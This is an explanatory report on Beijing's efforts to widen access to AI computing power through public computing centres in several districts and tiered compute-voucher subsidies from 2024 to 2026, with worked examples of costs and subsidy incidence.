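# Public AI computing centres, compute subsidies and vouchers in Beijing

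## What is Beijing trying to provide, and why do AI developers need it?

Since 2023 Beijing's city government has tried to give AI developers cheaper and easier access to the chips that train and run large models. It backs public computing centres, which are data centres where companies and researchers can rent AI chips. It also refunds part of what companies pay to rent chips, through subsidies it calls compute vouchers. "Compute" means the processing capacity of AI chips, which developers usually rent by the hour or by contract. This is the city's policy rather than the central government's, though it fits within national plans. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology (the Bureau) does most of the work, planning the city's compute and running the main voucher scheme.

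Beijing has many customers for computing power. By 24 September 2026, its developers had registered 319 generative AI models with the authorities, more than anywhere else in China, as 孙 and 张 reported in *北京：319款大模型完成备案，AI推动多行业较快增长* (2026).

### Why training takes thousands of linked chips

A large language model is, mechanically, a very long list of numbers called parameters. To train it, engineers repeatedly feed it small pieces of text (tokens), have it predict the next token, measure the error and adjust every parameter slightly. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. One modern chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, of which it might sustain 40 per cent in practice, would need about 475 years. Ten thousand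 such chips would need about 17 days if coordinating them took no extra time.

The chips also have to share the model, because it does not fit on one. Training typically takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1.6 terabytes in this example, while Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes. Engineers therefore divide the model and the text among the chips, which exchange results at every step. Slow connections leave expensive chips idle, and a single broken chip can halt the job. Beijing Daily (2025) reported that the city's Beijing AI Public Computing Platform has a monitoring system that predicts hardware failures, and that the platform completed over 99 per cent of training tasks in a year.

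Not every developer needs a cluster on this scale. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, says in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that training a large foundation model from scratch requires a cluster of about ten thousand high-end chips. It says a small or medium centre with about a hundredth of a large cluster's capacity is enough to train or adjust a model of roughly ten billion parameters or fewer, or to run a finished one. A start-up that adapts somebody else's model to hospital records therefore needs less computing capacity than Zhipu or Moonshot, two Beijing companies that train their own models.

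Few developers in either group buy all their chips. A training run lasts weeks, after which the chips may sit idle, and their owner also needs a building, a power supply and engineers to run them. Renting turns these expenses into a running cost. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) describes the service as a pool of chips that customers use over the internet, on demand, with metered billing.

Even companies with money cannot always buy chips. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, raised its capital spending by only 3 per cent in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, and missed its own target. Its president said this was because the company had long been unable to get the AI chips it wanted, according to 中国证券报 (2026). The same newspaper quoted Fang Lei of Jiuzhang, a compute supplier, as saying that a company building a foundation model can get around the problem by renting capacity from both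 Jiuzhang and its competitors and using it over a fast network. But Fang expects the customer to write the software that divides the work, which is more reasonable to ask of a large AI company than of one with ten people.

Smaller customers also have to worry about cost. One category in *算力券政策申报说明*, the voucher guide from the Bureau (北京市经信局), is open only to projects with compute contracts worth at least 20 million yuan, or nearly 3 million dollars. This suggests roughly how much the Bureau expects a serious industrial AI project to spend on compute. A small firm is unlikely to be able to sign a contract that large, and a supplier with scarce chips has good reason to prefer a customer who can.

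Universities pay the same prices out of research grants. Several in Beijing now offer free compute, as 新华社 reported in *北京多所高校提供免费“算力福利”，加速AI创新应用* (2026). The article opens with a doctoral student at Peking University asking a coding agent to design an algorithm for classifying land surfaces. This helps the student, but using a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train one.

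### What a petaflop measures

Beijing counts its AI compute in petaflops, which officials shorten to P. One petaflop is one quadrillion (10^15) arithmetic operations per second, and 1,000 P make an exaflop. An English-language report on the city's targets, *China, long seen as the world's factory, is now building AI* (Deng, 2026), mistakenly put a petaflop at one trillion operations, a thousandth of the correct figure.

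A bigger difficulty is that a chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it works with. The same chip can use numbers 32, 16 or 8 binary digits (bits) long, and shorter numbers give faster but less exact results. A petaflop figure therefore means little unless the precision is stated. Some officials do state it. For example, the 2024–2025 plan for the southern city of Shenzhen (深圳市) set a target of 25 exaflops for AI compute at 16-bit precision, with separate targets for ordinary servers at 32-bit and supercomputers at 64-bit. The announcements of Beijing's total don't state the precision.

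At 16-bit precision, the usual convention for AI compute in China, 10,000 P corresponds to roughly 10,100 Nvidia H100s in their most powerful version, which Nvidia rates at about 989 trillion operations per second. It corresponds to roughly 13,300 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, a leading Chinese alternative that Huawei's engineers put at about 750 trillion. Both speeds are theoretical peaks. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for the H100, which applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. At that speed, 5,050 H100s would make 10,000 P. Moving to 8-bit numbers doubles the speed again, so a total that doesn't state the precision or whether it assumes skipped zeros could be off by a factor of four.

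The figure also doesn't reflect how well the chips work together. Ten thousand petaflops can train a frontier model if the chips are in one building with fast connections, but usually not if they are spread across twenty. Xia Zhongmou, chief architect at the Chinese chip company Tecorigin, made a similar point in 北京日报's *北京要把算力中心“搬上天”* (2026), arguing that Chinese chips will compete on how clusters perform and not on the paper speed of a single card. A company selling cards that are slower on paper has reason to argue this, but Xia is right about the engineering. A petaflop total also includes installed capacity that nobody is using. CAICT found that use varied widely between AI computing centres, and that those built by local governments and state-owned companies in particular had room to improve.

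### Who does what

A new computing centre adds chips to the market, while a voucher only changes who can afford the chips that already exist. When those chips are scarce, suppliers may raise their prices and absorb part of the subsidy. Vouchers are quicker than building a centre, but the Bureau pays only after a company has used the compute, so the company must still find the money up front.

Besides running the vouchers, the Bureau supports owners who turn old data centres into AI computing centres, under 北京市经信局's *北京市存量数据中心优化工作方案*, a scheme for 2024–2027. The city's science and technology commission, which handles research funding and the Zhongguancun science park, has a less visible role. It issued the city's "AI+" action plan for 2024–2025 jointly with the Bureau and the municipal planning commission. The plan is listed in a register of official documents, 北京市司法局's *2024年10月北京市人民政府备案登记的行政规范性文件目录*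 (2024).

Districts also have their own subsidies and targets. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, usually called Yizhuang, sets aside 100 million yuan a year for its own vouchers, according to 北京经开区's *经开区2025年下半年“算力券”办事指南*. Companies can spend them with cloud providers as well as computing centres. *北京经开区智算规模将达到10万P* (北京青年报, 2026) reports that Yizhuang aims to have 100,000 P of AI compute by 2030. The whole city had less than that in mid-2026.

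State-owned companies do much of the building. China Mobile, the national telecoms operator, has a large site in the northern district of Changping, where it installed a system of about a thousand Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in September 2026. It plans another computing centre there, with about 100,000 square metres of floor space. According to 北京日报's *京北算力版图再扩容 约10万平方米算力中心明年开建* (2026), the centre has its planning permit and work should start in early 2027. The first compute should come into use in 2028, too late for companies that need chips now.

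Private clouds sell compute to the companies that claim vouchers, so public money can reach them through their customers. For open-source projects, the Bureau's guide also lists the clouds of Baidu, Alibaba, Kingsoft and ByteDance (Volcano Engine) among the platforms that can submit a developer's usage records. The guide excludes compute from a related company, so a cloud provider cannot collect a subsidy for renting chips to its own subsidiary.

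### How much compute the city has

The Bureau's 2024 infrastructure plan set a target of 45 exaflops (45,000 P) by 2025, according to China Policy's *Beijing is stepping up AI hub ambitions*. The city exceeded that target, adding 38,000 P during 2025 to end the year with 60,000 P. Li Hui, a deputy director of the Bureau, gave these figures at a press conference (王, 2026, *北京数字经济增加值突破2.4万亿元*), and subtracting one from the other puts the total at the start of 2025 at about 22,000 P. The city added another 22,000 P in the first half of 2026, bringing the total to 82,000 P, according to the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *Value Added in Beijing's Digital Economy Sector Grows by 7.8 Percent* (2026).

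The Bureau's targets require faster growth, to more than 130,000 P by the end of 2026 and about 200,000 P by 2027. But progress seems to have slowed over the summer. On 22 October the city's planning commission announced that Beijing had added 30,000 P from January to September, according to 新京报's *GDP增5.2%背后 北京做了哪些事？* (2026). If the commission counts as the Bureau does, the total was about 90,000 P at the end of September, only 8,000 P more than in June. The city would then need to add some 40,000 P in the last three months of the year, more than it added in the whole of 2025. This could still happen, because large centres open all at once. The city is also planning for more users. In November it promised more than 50,000 P of new compute for robotics companies alone, as 钛媒体's *北京：新增建设总规模超过50000PFlops的具身智能专用算力集群* reports.

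Beijing's 82 exaflops is a modest total for a city with so many AI developers. It was under 4 per cent of the 2,185 exaflops of AI compute (at 16-bit precision) that China had in use in June 2026, assuming Beijing's figure uses the same precision. Xinhua reported in *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) that by the end of September the national figure had reached 2,592 exaflops and 52 sites had more than 10,000 AI chips each.

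Much of the nearby capacity is in Hebei, the province surrounding Beijing, where land is easier to find. Under 北京市政府's *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划*, its digital economy plan to 2030, Beijing will keep a base of compute inside the city, draw more from outside and manage the two together. The plan lists sites in Hebei, Tianjin, Inner Mongolia and Shanxi, and limits network delay to 3 milliseconds from the area around Beijing and 5 milliseconds from the west. Distance matters little for training, because the chips need to be close to each other, not to the customer.

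It is unclear whether the 82,000 P already includes such places, because the Bureau's announcement gives neither locations nor owners. Its Chinese wording, relayed by 每日经济新闻 in *北京：下半年将布局建设Token工厂 力争新增智能算力5万P* (2026), refers to the "scale of supply" and mentions the cross-regional building programme in the same sentence, which could suggest a broad count. Regional figures suggest a narrower one. Hebei alone had 556 exaflops, and Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei together hold 30 per cent of the national total, according to *京津冀智算供需清单发布 三地将加快构建环京算力供给走廊* (贡 and 潘, 2026). Thirty per cent of the June total is about 655 exaflops. Subtracting Hebei's share leaves about 100 for Beijing and Tianjin, enough to cover Beijing's 82 without counting any capacity in Hebei. This is only suggestive, since rounding in the 30 per cent figure could move the remainder by ten exaflops in either direction.

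Zhang Jinrui, an official in the Bureau's digital industry division, announced the 2027 target of 200,000 P. China Daily reported that the plan included large clusters in Hebei and Tianjin, built with telecoms operators and internet companies, and further supply from Inner Mongolia, Ningxia and Qinghai. If the city includes those sites in its total, part of the rise from 82,000 P to 200,000 P will come from counting a larger area.

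It is also not stated whether the present total includes private clouds, but it probably does, because public centres alone seem unlikely to account for it. The best-known public centre, the Beijing AI Public Computing Platform, has 10,000 P, about an eighth of the mid-2026 figure. There are others, but the city's plan to 2030 lists increasing the supply of public compute separately from expanding the total, which suggests that the total includes more than public compute.

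## Which public computing centres has Beijing built, and who can use them?

A "public" computing centre in Beijing need not be government-owned, and customers normally pay to use it. In 2023 the Beijing Municipal Government promised to build or renovate a group of "commercial public computing centers". The city also called on large cloud companies that year to pool their compute for local companies and research institutes, according to South China Morning Post's *Beijing launches state-backed AI platform to meet country’s rising demand*.

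### Where the city planned to build

The Bureau chose the main sites in a plan for 2024–2027, which it issued with the city's telecoms regulator in April 2024. It has since filed the plan as an official document, though the newspaper had called it a draft in *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips*. The plan is listed in the city's register, Beijing Municipal Bureau of Justice's *北京市司法局关于印发《2025年4月北京市人民政府备案登记的行政规范性文件目录》的通知* (2025), and in the Bureau's industrial yearbook, *北京工业年鉴 2025*.

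The aim was to concentrate AI chips in a few large sites. The plan has four areas for centres of 1,000 P or more: Haidian in the north-west, Chaoyang in the east, Yizhuang in the south-east, and Shijingshan and Mentougou together in the west. Priority goes to two clusters of 10,000 P each, which together would provide 44 per cent of the 45,000 P that the Bureau wanted the city to have by 2025. China Policy wrongly lists three districts for the two clusters, "Haidian, Chaoyang and Yizhuang", probably because it confused the clusters with the areas, which the plan treats separately.

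Some of the new capacity should come from existing data centres. The Bureau's scheme for these mainly targets sites that use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year and waste too much of it on cooling and other overheads. Their owners can take money for an energy-saving refit or support for conversion to an AI computing centre, but not both. A site at the 5-million threshold draws about 570 kilowatts on average. With efficient cooling, that could power roughly 45 servers with eight Nvidia H100s each, or about 350 P. Conversions of this size can add useful capacity for small customers, but matching one of the priority clusters would take nearly thirty of them, spread across separate sites.

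The city has since changed where it plans to put new centres. In November 2026 北京日报 reported that new sites inside Beijing would go near industry, near renewable energy or in the mountains. It listed three belts: Yanqing, Mentougou and Fangshan; Changping and Haidian; and Yizhuang and Tongzhou. The list, which was not exhaustive, did not include Chaoyang or Shijingshan, built-up districts where land for a large data centre is presumably harder to find.

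### The large centre in Haidian

The Beijing AI Public Computing Platform is at Shangzhuang, in the north of Haidian district. Construction started on 15 September 2023, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025), and the platform opened that December with 500 P. The operator planned to reach 1,500 P in the first quarter of 2024, but in March it switched on a cluster of 3,500 P. A year later the platform passed 10,000 P, the size the Bureau had set for each priority cluster.

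A model that takes about 17 days to train on 10,000 P, like the 100-billion-parameter example above, would have taken almost a year on the original 500 P. The South China Morning Post compared the original 500 P with the 1,194 petaflops of Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer. This comparison makes the platform look far more powerful than it was, because Frontier's figure is for 64-bit arithmetic and the platform's is almost certainly for the shorter numbers used in AI.

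News reports disagreed about who runs it. The South China Morning Post named Beijing Energy Holding, a state-owned energy group, while TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, named Beijing Energy International Holding as both builder and operator. Beijing Energy International is a clean-power company listed in Hong Kong, and Beijing Energy Holding is its largest shareholder. TechNode's report is probably more exact, since it links to the subsidiary's own announcement.

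An energy company makes some sense as the operator because computing centres use a lot of electricity. Ten thousand H100s can draw about 7 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. Beijing Energy said it wanted to run the platform entirely on green energy, but gave no date.

The city did not name the chips when it announced the expansion to 10,000 P. Developers would need to know which chips they are, because software written for Nvidia's chips may need a lot of work to run well on Chinese ones. CAICT lists help with moving models between chips among the main services a computing centre should offer.

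It is also unclear who gets to use most of the platform. At the launch, Beijing Energy said it was for universities, research institutes, and small and medium-sized companies, which faced an "acute shortage of computing power". But it signed agreements that day with Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu, neither of which fits that description. The agreements also covered green energy and cloud services, so they don't show that Zhipu has trained a model there. By March 2025 the city was presenting the platform as a place to train and run general-purpose models with a trillion parameters, which few companies attempt.

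These customers compete for the same chips. CAICT considers about 100 P enough for a small model. At that size, the platform could host about a hundred projects at once, or it could give one large developer all its capacity for several weeks. Neither the two news reports on Beijing Energy's launch announcement nor the city's account of the expansion explains how the operator chooses among them.

### Smaller centres in Mentougou, Chaoyang and Shijingshan

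The Western Beijing AI Valley in Mentougou, on the city's western edge, uses Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei founded it with local government bodies, and the Beijing branch of China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, supplied infrastructure. *PRC Launches First Algorithm Registration Center, Strengthening AI and Data Regulation*, an analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, put its capacity at 500 P in 2024 and reported a forecast of 1,000 P by the end of that year.

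In October 2025, the AI Valley's computing cluster in Mentougou may still have been 300 P short of its forecast 1,000 P. That month a new technology park in the district advertised a 700 P centre as Beijing's first "fully domestically developed and controllable" one, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *ZGC (Jingxi) AI Technology Park Opens* (2025). Six months earlier, Yan Xinyu, a manager at Beijing Ascend Innovative AI, had described the AI Valley's cluster as the city's "first self-innovated" one. The two are probably the same centre, since two centres in one district are unlikely to have both been first.

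A centre this small is better suited to adapting models than to training large ones from scratch, and its managers seem to agree. In Science and Technology Daily's *Beijing's AI Valley Leads in Industry Development* (2025), Yan discussed a new "model tuning workshop", which helps research institutes and traditional companies choose an existing model and adjust it to their needs. Metabrain AGI, a company in the valley, worked with the local emergency management bureau on a model for fire prevention and flood relief. Han Yu, a product manager at the company, praised the computing resources, but the newspaper did not report how much compute the company used or what it paid.

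The AI Valley also supplies compute to a model registration centre, which opened in July 2024. Staff there help developers prepare the required filings for large language models and register intellectual property in algorithms and data. The district government set up the registration centre with Huawei and Zhongguancun Development Group, a state-owned developer of science parks. The first companies to register included Baichuan, iFlytek and ModelBest, but companies can register an algorithm in Mentougou without having trained it at the computing centre there. The Jamestown Foundation sees the arrangement as a sign of growing state involvement in AI, since the same public bodies now provide both the chips and the help with regulation. This could also be convenient for small companies without a legal department.

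Chaoyang has a larger centre, the Beijing Digital Economy Computing Power Center in Jiuxianqiao, an old electronics district. It was completed by February 2025. Beijing Municipal Government's *Construction of Beijing Digital Economy Computing Power Center Completed* (2025) describes it as "E-level", which means at least 1,000 P, but doesn't give an exact figure. The site also houses a centre for companies that make films and other media with AI. The city calls it China's "first large-scale, high-performance computing power infrastructure", which is doubtful because Shangzhuang alone had already had a 3,500 P cluster running for almost a year.

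The operator in Chaoyang is 北电数智, a subsidiary of the state-owned Beijing Electronics Holding. It mixes chips from several Chinese makers and tests which models run well on which chips, according to its own entry in CCIDnet's *2024年度产业数字服务优秀案例汇编*, a collection of industry case studies. The testing could spare customers much of the trial and error. But a training job that spans fast and slow chips tends to run at the speed of the slow ones unless the software divides the work carefully. The company says its software handles this and lowers the cost, but gives no prices or test results.

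Shijingshan's centre opened in May 2024 with 200 petaflops of computing power, equivalent to about 200 H100s. Bosu Technology, a subsidiary of Netnic, owns and operates it. Shijingshan District Government's *Shijingshan District's First 200-Petaflop Computing Power Put into Use* (2024) describes the operation as "market-oriented". The district expected customers in finance, large models and digital twins, which are computer simulations of real objects such as factories.

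Together these four centres have at least 11,900 P, using the latest published size for each and the minimum for Chaoyang. Shangzhuang accounts for more than four-fifths of this. The Jamestown Foundation cited an industry association's count of just over 5,000 P across Beijing's computing centres in June 2024, when Shangzhuang, Mentougou and Shijingshan had about 4,200 P between them. CAICT gives a citywide total of over 33,000 P after an increase of 8,620 P during 2024, so the city must have had far more than 5,000 P by that June. The association was therefore probably counting only centres of this kind.

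Yizhuang is harder to compare with these districts because its vouchers also work at commercial clouds, so a company there can get subsidised compute without going through any one local centre. It appears in both the 2024 plan and the newer map, and has a very large target for 2030.

### How a developer gets access

The most direct way to use a centre is to sign a contract with its operator or with a cloud company. A large customer can negotiate over the number of chips, the network between them and what happens when a chip breaks. A small customer has less bargaining power and may not know which centres have chips free.

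The 2024 plan includes a city platform to connect the computing centres and help run them, which should make idle chips easier to find. Centres report their spare capacity to this kind of platform, which sends each customer's job to a centre with suitable chips. CAICT describes two such platforms that were already working elsewhere. By July 2025 Shanghai's had connected more than 18,000 P, some of it as far away as Xinjiang. The one in Wuxi, a smaller city near Shanghai, had connected 20 centres with 3,555 P, but had served only 17 companies, which spent 24 million yuan in total. Finding customers seems to be harder than connecting the centres, at least in a city with fewer AI companies than Beijing.

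Since January 2026, a company called NCMatch has run a "computing power service hall" in Shijingshan, where staff advise customers in person, arrange purchases and help with installation and maintenance. Customers can rent a single server while writing software and move to a large cluster when they are ready to train. The hall also has an online matching system, and NCMatch has agreements with the three national telecoms operators and two other suppliers, according to Shijingshan District Government's *Buying Computing Power Like Shopping in a Supermarket* (2026).

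The district gave no prices, and the official announcements for Shangzhuang, Mentougou, Chaoyang and Shijingshan don't include a price list either. CAICT surveyed prices across China and found that suppliers usually quote large training jobs per server per month, and smaller jobs per chip per hour. The billing unit can affect a user's bill more than the advertised rate. A start-up that needs eight chips for 20 hours uses 160 chip-hours, but if it has to rent an eight-chip server for a 30-day month, it pays for 5,760.

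China Mobile's cloud, which has a site in Changping, now supports Chinese chips from Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Moore Threads and Enflame, 北京日报 reported in November. If one type is sold out, customers can switch to another, provided their software runs on it.

Comparing suppliers may become easier, because the city promises in its digital economy plan to 2030 to set up a system for assessing the quality of public compute and certifying it in grades. If the assessors measure how fast real models train and how often jobs fail, buyers would learn much more from the grades than from a petaflop figure.

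### How full the centres are

Utilisation is the share of installed compute that is in use. New users have to wait when a centre is nearly full, and the owner has wasted money if it is empty. Beijing's utilisation is sometimes given as over 85 per cent, but this figure deserves little weight without a published source and method.

CAICT found that use was uneven, especially at state-led centres, which is a reason for doubt. Its November 2025 report also described a tendency to focus on construction and neglect operation, though CAICT thought this was changing. CAICT is itself a state institute, which makes its criticism of state-led centres more credible. But it gave no average for use and did not name the weak performers.

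Its finding is also national, so it can't refute a figure for Beijing. The city has far more AI developers than most places that have built a computing centre, so its chips are probably less idle than those in a city with no AI industry. Some centres elsewhere also report high use. CAICT's own examples include one in Ningbo, an eastern port city, at over 80 per cent, and one in the small inland city of Lichuan that passed 80 per cent within three months. These are showcase projects, but they make 85 per cent in Beijing plausible.

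Even an accurate utilisation figure could mean either the share of chips that customers have rented or the share running a job at a given moment. A company that reserves a thousand chips for a month and uses them for two weeks would raise the first figure much more than the second. Neither measures how much work the chips do. CAICT reports that training jobs typically run well below a cluster's theoretical speed, and that reaching 40 to 50 per cent of it is a good result. If customers rented 85 per cent of Shangzhuang's 10,000 P, kept every rented chip busy and reached 45 per cent of theoretical speed, they would get about 3,800 P of actual computation.

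## How do the compute vouchers work, and what have they paid?

Compute vouchers started small. In 2023 the Bureau's director, Jiang Guangzhi, said the city was offering about 40 million yuan ($5.5 million) towards compute for training AI models and applications, as Ben Jiang reported in *Beijing now home to half of China-developed AI models*. The city had about 40 large language models at the time, so an equal split would have given each about 1 million yuan.

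The Bureau seems to have published a formal scheme that October. *Recouping with coupons* (2023), a briefing from the research firm Trivium China, said that many promising AI companies found compute too expensive. The rules have changed every year since.

### Three rounds of rules

| Round | Who could apply | Share refunded, up to | Most per applicant | Minimum spending on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
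| 2024 | Software and manufacturing companies training or using models for particular industries | 20% of the contract | 2 million yuan a year | None |
| 2025 | Developers of large models, and platforms that host models for other companies | 20% of actual cost | 30 million yuan | 80 million yuan |
| 2025 | Developers of general-purpose agents (software that uses a model to carry out tasks) | 20% of actual cost | 30 million yuan | 20 million yuan |
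| 2026 | New-type research institutes | 50% | 30 million yuan | None |
| 2026 | Industrial and software projects that fit national or city AI plans | 20% | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan |
| 2026 | Open-source projects | 20% | 1 million yuan | None |
| 2026 | Models registered since 1 January 2026 | 10% | 300,000 yuan | None |

The 2024 rules spread the money in small amounts. Any contract above 10 million yuan reached the subsidy limit, so the vouchers did little for a company training a large model from scratch.

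In 2025 the Bureau set much stricter conditions but offered much more money. Besides meeting the minimum spending, a hosting platform had to process at least a trillion tokens a day and serve more than 500 companies, while an agent needed over 50,000 daily users. Few companies probably met these conditions, but a developer that spent the minimum of 80 million yuan could get back 16 million, eight times the previous year's limit.

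The 2026 rules make small developers eligible again and reduce the amount large companies can claim. Payments in the second category are now nearly the same for every project, because a project needs at least 20 million yuan in contracts to qualify and reaches the 5 million yuan limit at 25 million. A company that spent 150 million yuan could get 30 million back in 2025 but only 5 million in 2026.

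The best terms now go to new-type research institutes, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which have more freedom over hiring and funding than traditional state institutes. To qualify, their projects must be in areas such as robotics, agents, AI for science or "world models", which predict how an environment will change. The Bureau's guide doesn't explain the shift, but large companies may need the money less. AI companies in Beijing raised more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to the city government's account of a July press conference.

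### What the Bureau will pay for

The supplier must be unrelated to the customer. Under the 2026 definition, neither side may own any part of the other, even indirectly, and they may not share directors or senior managers, or have an agreement to split revenue or risk. A start-up that has sold even a small stake to a cloud company therefore can't claim for compute it rents from that company. This could be awkward for start-ups, because a cloud company that invests in them is also an obvious place to rent chips.

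The vouchers cover only AI compute, so if a supplier charges one price for chips, storage, networking and security, the customer has to separate out the cost of the chips. The Bureau asks for the full contract, invoices or proof of payment, and the supplier's record of what the customer used. The price must be in line with the market. Since 2026 the Bureau has refused to subsidise equipment that national authorities consider a security risk.

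Since 2025, all levels of government together may cover at most half the approved cost of a contract. A research institute that gets the full 50 per cent from the Bureau can't claim more for that contract from its district. Applicants also can't combine the Bureau's voucher with compute money from another city-level scheme. In 2024 they had to promise to keep their company in Beijing for five years, but the pledges for 2025 and 2026 don't include this requirement.

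### Two firms under the three rounds

Suppose a firm rents 100 million yuan of compute and meets all the other conditions. Twenty per cent of its bill is 20 million yuan, but the 2024 rules would have capped this at 2 million. The firm could have received the full 20 million in 2025, and it could get 5 million under the second category in 2026.

A start-up that rents 2 million yuan of compute could have received 400,000 yuan in 2024. In 2025 it would have received nothing, because the lowest minimum spending requirement was 20 million yuan. In 2026 it can get 200,000 yuan if it has newly registered a model, or 400,000 yuan if it qualifies as an open-source project, but it can't claim under both categories.

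A firm's location can affect its subsidy more than the Bureau's rules do. Yizhuang refunds up to 30 per cent of a compute bill, capped at 20 million yuan per firm each year, according to 北京经开区's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026). The start-up could get another 600,000 yuan there. With the voucher for new models, its total would be 800,000 yuan, or 40 per cent of its bill, which is within the 50 per cent ceiling. But five firms claiming the maximum would use up Yizhuang's 100 million yuan for the year.

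### Vouchers for smaller firms

The city's science and technology commission started its own compute vouchers in September 2026, for small technology companies and start-up teams. They cover up to 25 per cent of a contract. The yearly limit is 200,000 yuan, or 500,000 for a firm in a recognised incubator, according to 北京青年报. If the start-up with the 2 million yuan bill were in such an incubator, it could get the full 500,000, more than it could get from the Bureau.

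The commission issues these vouchers online in batches, each available until it runs out. The supplier, rather than the customer, applies to redeem them. This should reduce paperwork for small firms, and help their cash flow if the supplier deducts the voucher from the bill. Suppliers must be able to offer at least 300 P of AI compute, which would rule out the Shijingshan centre at its published size of 200 P.

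Other schemes are similar in size. A draft policy for the city's sub-centre, in the eastern district of Tongzhou, offers up to 30 per cent, capped at 500,000 yuan per firm. The Bureau's general voucher for small businesses covers 30 per cent of the cost of services such as installing or adjusting a large model, up to 200,000 yuan, according to 北京市经济和信息化局's *2026年北京市中小企业服务券工作指南* (2026).

A start-up now has to compare several sets of rules, some of which exclude each other. Shanghai's offer to young companies is simpler. Its July 2025 plan generally covers up to 30 per cent of the cost of renting compute, but the city and its districts can together cover up to the full cost for as long as a year, with priority for small, early-stage firms.

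### Finding the cash first

The Bureau pays afterwards, so the start-up in the example must first pay its supplier the full 2 million yuan, even if it will get 200,000 back. If it has only 1.8 million in the bank, the voucher doesn't help it sign the contract.

Companies can wait a long time to be paid. The Bureau's 2025 round covered compute used since 21 May 2024, so a company that paid a bill that month could not apply until the following year. In Yizhuang, companies that rented chips in January 2026 could not apply until 31 August. Officials then had to check the documents, consult experts, send the accounts to an outside auditor and publish the names of successful applicants before paying.

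Companies also have to rent compute before they know the rules. The 2025 and 2026 rounds both covered periods that began the year before, so they partly subsidised rentals that companies had already decided on. Those companies may have expected another round, but nobody renting chips in May 2024 could have known that the minimum would rise from nothing to 80 million yuan.

The 2026 round includes a pilot that removes most of the paperwork for open-source projects. Developers publish their project on one of several approved platforms, and a city agency chooses which projects to support. The platform then submits the usage records and contracts, so a small team doesn't have to prepare an application. The Bureau pays the developer directly, but still only after the compute has been used.

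Yizhuang also offers model vouchers, which subsidise the use of another company's model rather than chip rental. In July 2026 it opened a platform that takes the subsidy off the price immediately. Beijing E-Town (2026), the district's official account, says companies get up to 65 per cent off with "no advance payment and no waiting". A package worth 1,000 yuan can cost as little as 350, according to 北京青年报. With the district's ordinary model vouchers, companies pay first and claim back at most 50 per cent, up to 5 million yuan a year, as 北京经开区's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026) explains.

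The platform is also open to much smaller customers than the Bureau's model voucher, which pays up to half the cost of using a model over the internet, but only for purchases of at least 100,000 yuan. Yanqing, a district on the city's northern edge, has since opened a platform like Yizhuang's, offering 34 models and discounts of up to 50 per cent. At the launch, one entrepreneur claimed a 100-yuan trial voucher, 北京日报 reported.

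Instant discounts are easier to apply to model use than to chip rental. The platform sets the price of model use and meters every token, so it can calculate the subsidy itself. By contrast, a contract for a training cluster may run for months and involve a negotiated price and disputes over broken machines. Yizhuang has promised to add compute vouchers to its platform, but companies claiming for the first half of 2026 still had to pay first and apply afterwards.

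### What the vouchers have paid

Zhang Jinrui of the Bureau said in January 2026 that Beijing had allocated over 700 million yuan (about $100 million) in compute subsidies since 2023. Zhang said the subsidies had cut compute costs by more than 15 per cent for nearly 100 companies, according to China Daily. CGTN, the state broadcaster's international arm, reported on the same press conference but put the total at more than 7 billion yuan.

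The limits on each voucher make 7 billion yuan very unlikely. Split between 100 firms, it would come to 70 million each. Under the Bureau's rules, a firm could get at most 2 million in 2024 and 30 million in 2025, so 100 firms receiving the maximum in both rounds would have got 3.2 billion in total. Adding the 40 million announced in 2023 and a few years of Yizhuang's vouchers would still leave the total far below 7 billion.

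The Bureau's budget also suggests that the 7 billion yuan figure is wrong. The Bureau spent 7.23 billion yuan in total in 2025, according to its accounts, so vouchers worth 7 billion would have used up almost a full year of its spending. The error probably came from translation. Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million, called *yi*, and a translator can easily turn seven *yi* (700 million) into 7 billion. CGTN's dollar figure is also ten times too high, which suggests that somebody converted it from the wrong yuan total.

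The main text of the accounts doesn't show how much was spent on vouchers in 2025. The city pays for vouchers from its fund for high-end industries, and the accounts combine this kind of spending with other support for industry and information technology, for a total of 4.82 billion yuan. The total was 27 per cent over the original budget, an increase the Bureau attributes to money added during the year for high-end industry projects. Vouchers may have been part of that increase.

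The January figures of 700 million yuan and 100 firms give an average of 7 million yuan each. That is well above the 2024 limit, so most of the money probably came from the 2025 round, which was open only to firms spending at least 20 million yuan on compute. Neither China Daily nor CGTN named the recipients.

The total is not especially large for a city of Beijing's importance in AI. Shanghai promised 600 million yuan in compute vouchers in its July 2025 plan alone. Beijing's sums may grow, since in its July 2026 measures to promote AI agents the city promised more support through compute vouchers and encouraged districts to try vouchers for tokens, according to 证券时报's *北京：支持创新主体建设“Token工厂” 加大算力券等支持力度*.

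### Who gains when chips are scarce

Vouchers do not add chips, and officials in Beijing said in July 2026 that a shortage of high-performance compute was still holding the industry back.

Suppose customers have rented every chip in a market at 10 yuan an hour, and the government begins to refund 20 per cent of everybody's bill. A customer who was willing to pay 10 yuan can now pay 12.50, because the government refunds 2.50. With no extra chips to rent, customers bid against each other until the price reaches 12.50. After the refund they still pay 10 yuan, and the suppliers get the whole subsidy.

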